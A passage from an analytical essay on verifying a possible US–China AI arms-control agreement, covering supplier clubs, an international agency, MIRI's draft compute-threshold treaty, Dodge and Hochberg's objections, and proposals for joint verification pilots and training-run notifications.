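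A supplier club could deal with those hosts by selling accelerators only to buyers that accepted monitors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, similarly sets conditions for selling nuclear equipment, including international inspections in the buyer's country. A chip club without China would be little more than an export-control alliance, because nobody would inspect American data centres on China's behalf. If China joined, it would have to apply the same conditions to Huawei's exports, and the members would still need to inspect each other. Cutting off supply would also be a slow punishment, since the chips a country already owned would keep working for years.

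An international agency could employ neutral inspectors, which might help with Taiwan. Beijing would find this design easier to accept because it supports a central UN role, but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American membership unlikely for now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers outside oversight necessary because developers' own reports are not enough. The agency would have trouble punishing its most important members. If it copied the IAEA and referred violations to the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The agency could still publish its findings, and the other country could respond.

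Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and both countries could also keep gathering their own evidence. Other governments would join to gain security and access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

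The treaty's rules are much stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for any above 10^22. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days, which means many university laboratories would need approval. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could legally repeat either run. The treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers as well as hardware.

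MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and possibly expose sensitive information. It accepts these drawbacks because it expects an unrestricted race to be far worse. It also concedes that the political will does not yet exist, and proposes introducing the treaty in stages.

Any of these designs would need rules for leaving the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. For AI, a notice period is useful only if the monitors stay in place until it ends. Otherwise, a government with a large enough cluster could finish a forbidden run long before then. An agreement could treat early removal of a tap or seal as a violation. That would not physically stop a major power, but other governments would know immediately what it was doing.

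### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants a treaty because it plans to cheat. In their view, American companies would mostly comply because courts would enforce the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

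This difference in legal systems is a good reason not to rely on promises or paperwork, but inspectors who count chips or compare recorded traffic with a declaration don't need Chinese courts to enforce anything. If China joined a halt, the United States would keep its lead, so China would gain only by cheating on a large scale without detection. Huawei's small output would make that harder, though not impossible.

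Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is technically almost impossible. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing email at noon without any visible change in the hardware. They argue that hours of computing, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. (By their own account, an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of this part of the article.)

They are largely right about weights and talent. Their example of the brief and the phishing email is a strong argument against rules on how people use a model, but it barely applies to a limit on training. Hours of computing are much easier to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concluded that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

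Dodge and Hochberg also object that companies' secret models make effective verification impossible. Lawfare suggests cryptographic methods that would keep the models secret. Such methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, are not ready for a treaty, and Baker and colleagues found unsolved problems in every technical layer they examined. Dodge and Hochberg's case is therefore stronger for what governments could verify today than for what they could verify in several years.

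They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud access, software and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite smuggling through Singapore, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services, as signs that a treaty would be impossible to enforce. These cases are better evidence against denial than against a treaty, because denial is the policy the buyers were evading.

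Denial would also become less effective over time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. Even then, the United States would have lost much of its leverage by 2036, and would have less to offer if it later decided it needed an agreement.

Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Accurate monitoring does not prevent such inaction. The parties would have to decide in advance how to respond to a violation, and choose a response they would really carry out. Resuming their own development is at least a threat both governments could easily carry out, but it would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop.

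### What could begin before a treaty

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, inspectors could test a claim that a particular cluster did no training above 10^26 operations in March, but they could not verify a promise to develop AI responsibly.

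Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits and audits fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and taps or power meters under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues do not claim that the methods are ready. They call for more research and testing, and for work with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries can accept.

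Joint research could start with equipment that reveals few secrets. American and Chinese engineers could build a small trusted cluster and use it to re-run published models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so neither side would have to bring the weights of its best models. They could also take apart each other's network taps. IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for them.

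Those institutes would need more staff and money. According to Delo, the main American body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British equivalent. China has at least seven government agencies with an interest in the subject but no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years and produce several overlapping arrangements, such as technical exchanges under political supervision, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

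A pilot would be the next step. Each country could offer one small commercial data centre with no military customers and let the other side attach taps and meters. The hosts would sometimes hide a training run on purpose, and the visitors would try to find it. Afterwards, the hosts could examine the visitors' records to see what else the visitors had learned. A pilot would replace some simulated results with real ones, though it would not show how well the methods worked against a government hiding a whole site. A third country such as Singapore could host the pilot if neither government wanted foreign inspectors at home.

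Notification could begin even sooner, through the new incident channel. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, which each could check by satellite. A training run has no such visible start, so a notice of one would at first be only a declaration. The other government could still compare it with satellite images, known chip purchases and the models that later appeared.

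Such notices would not slow anyone's development, so they should be compatible with both governments' stated positions. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and, as Delo points out, no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to it. The government also stopped requiring notice of large training runs when it revoked Executive Order 14110. It would have to restore a rule of this kind before it could promise China reliable warnings.
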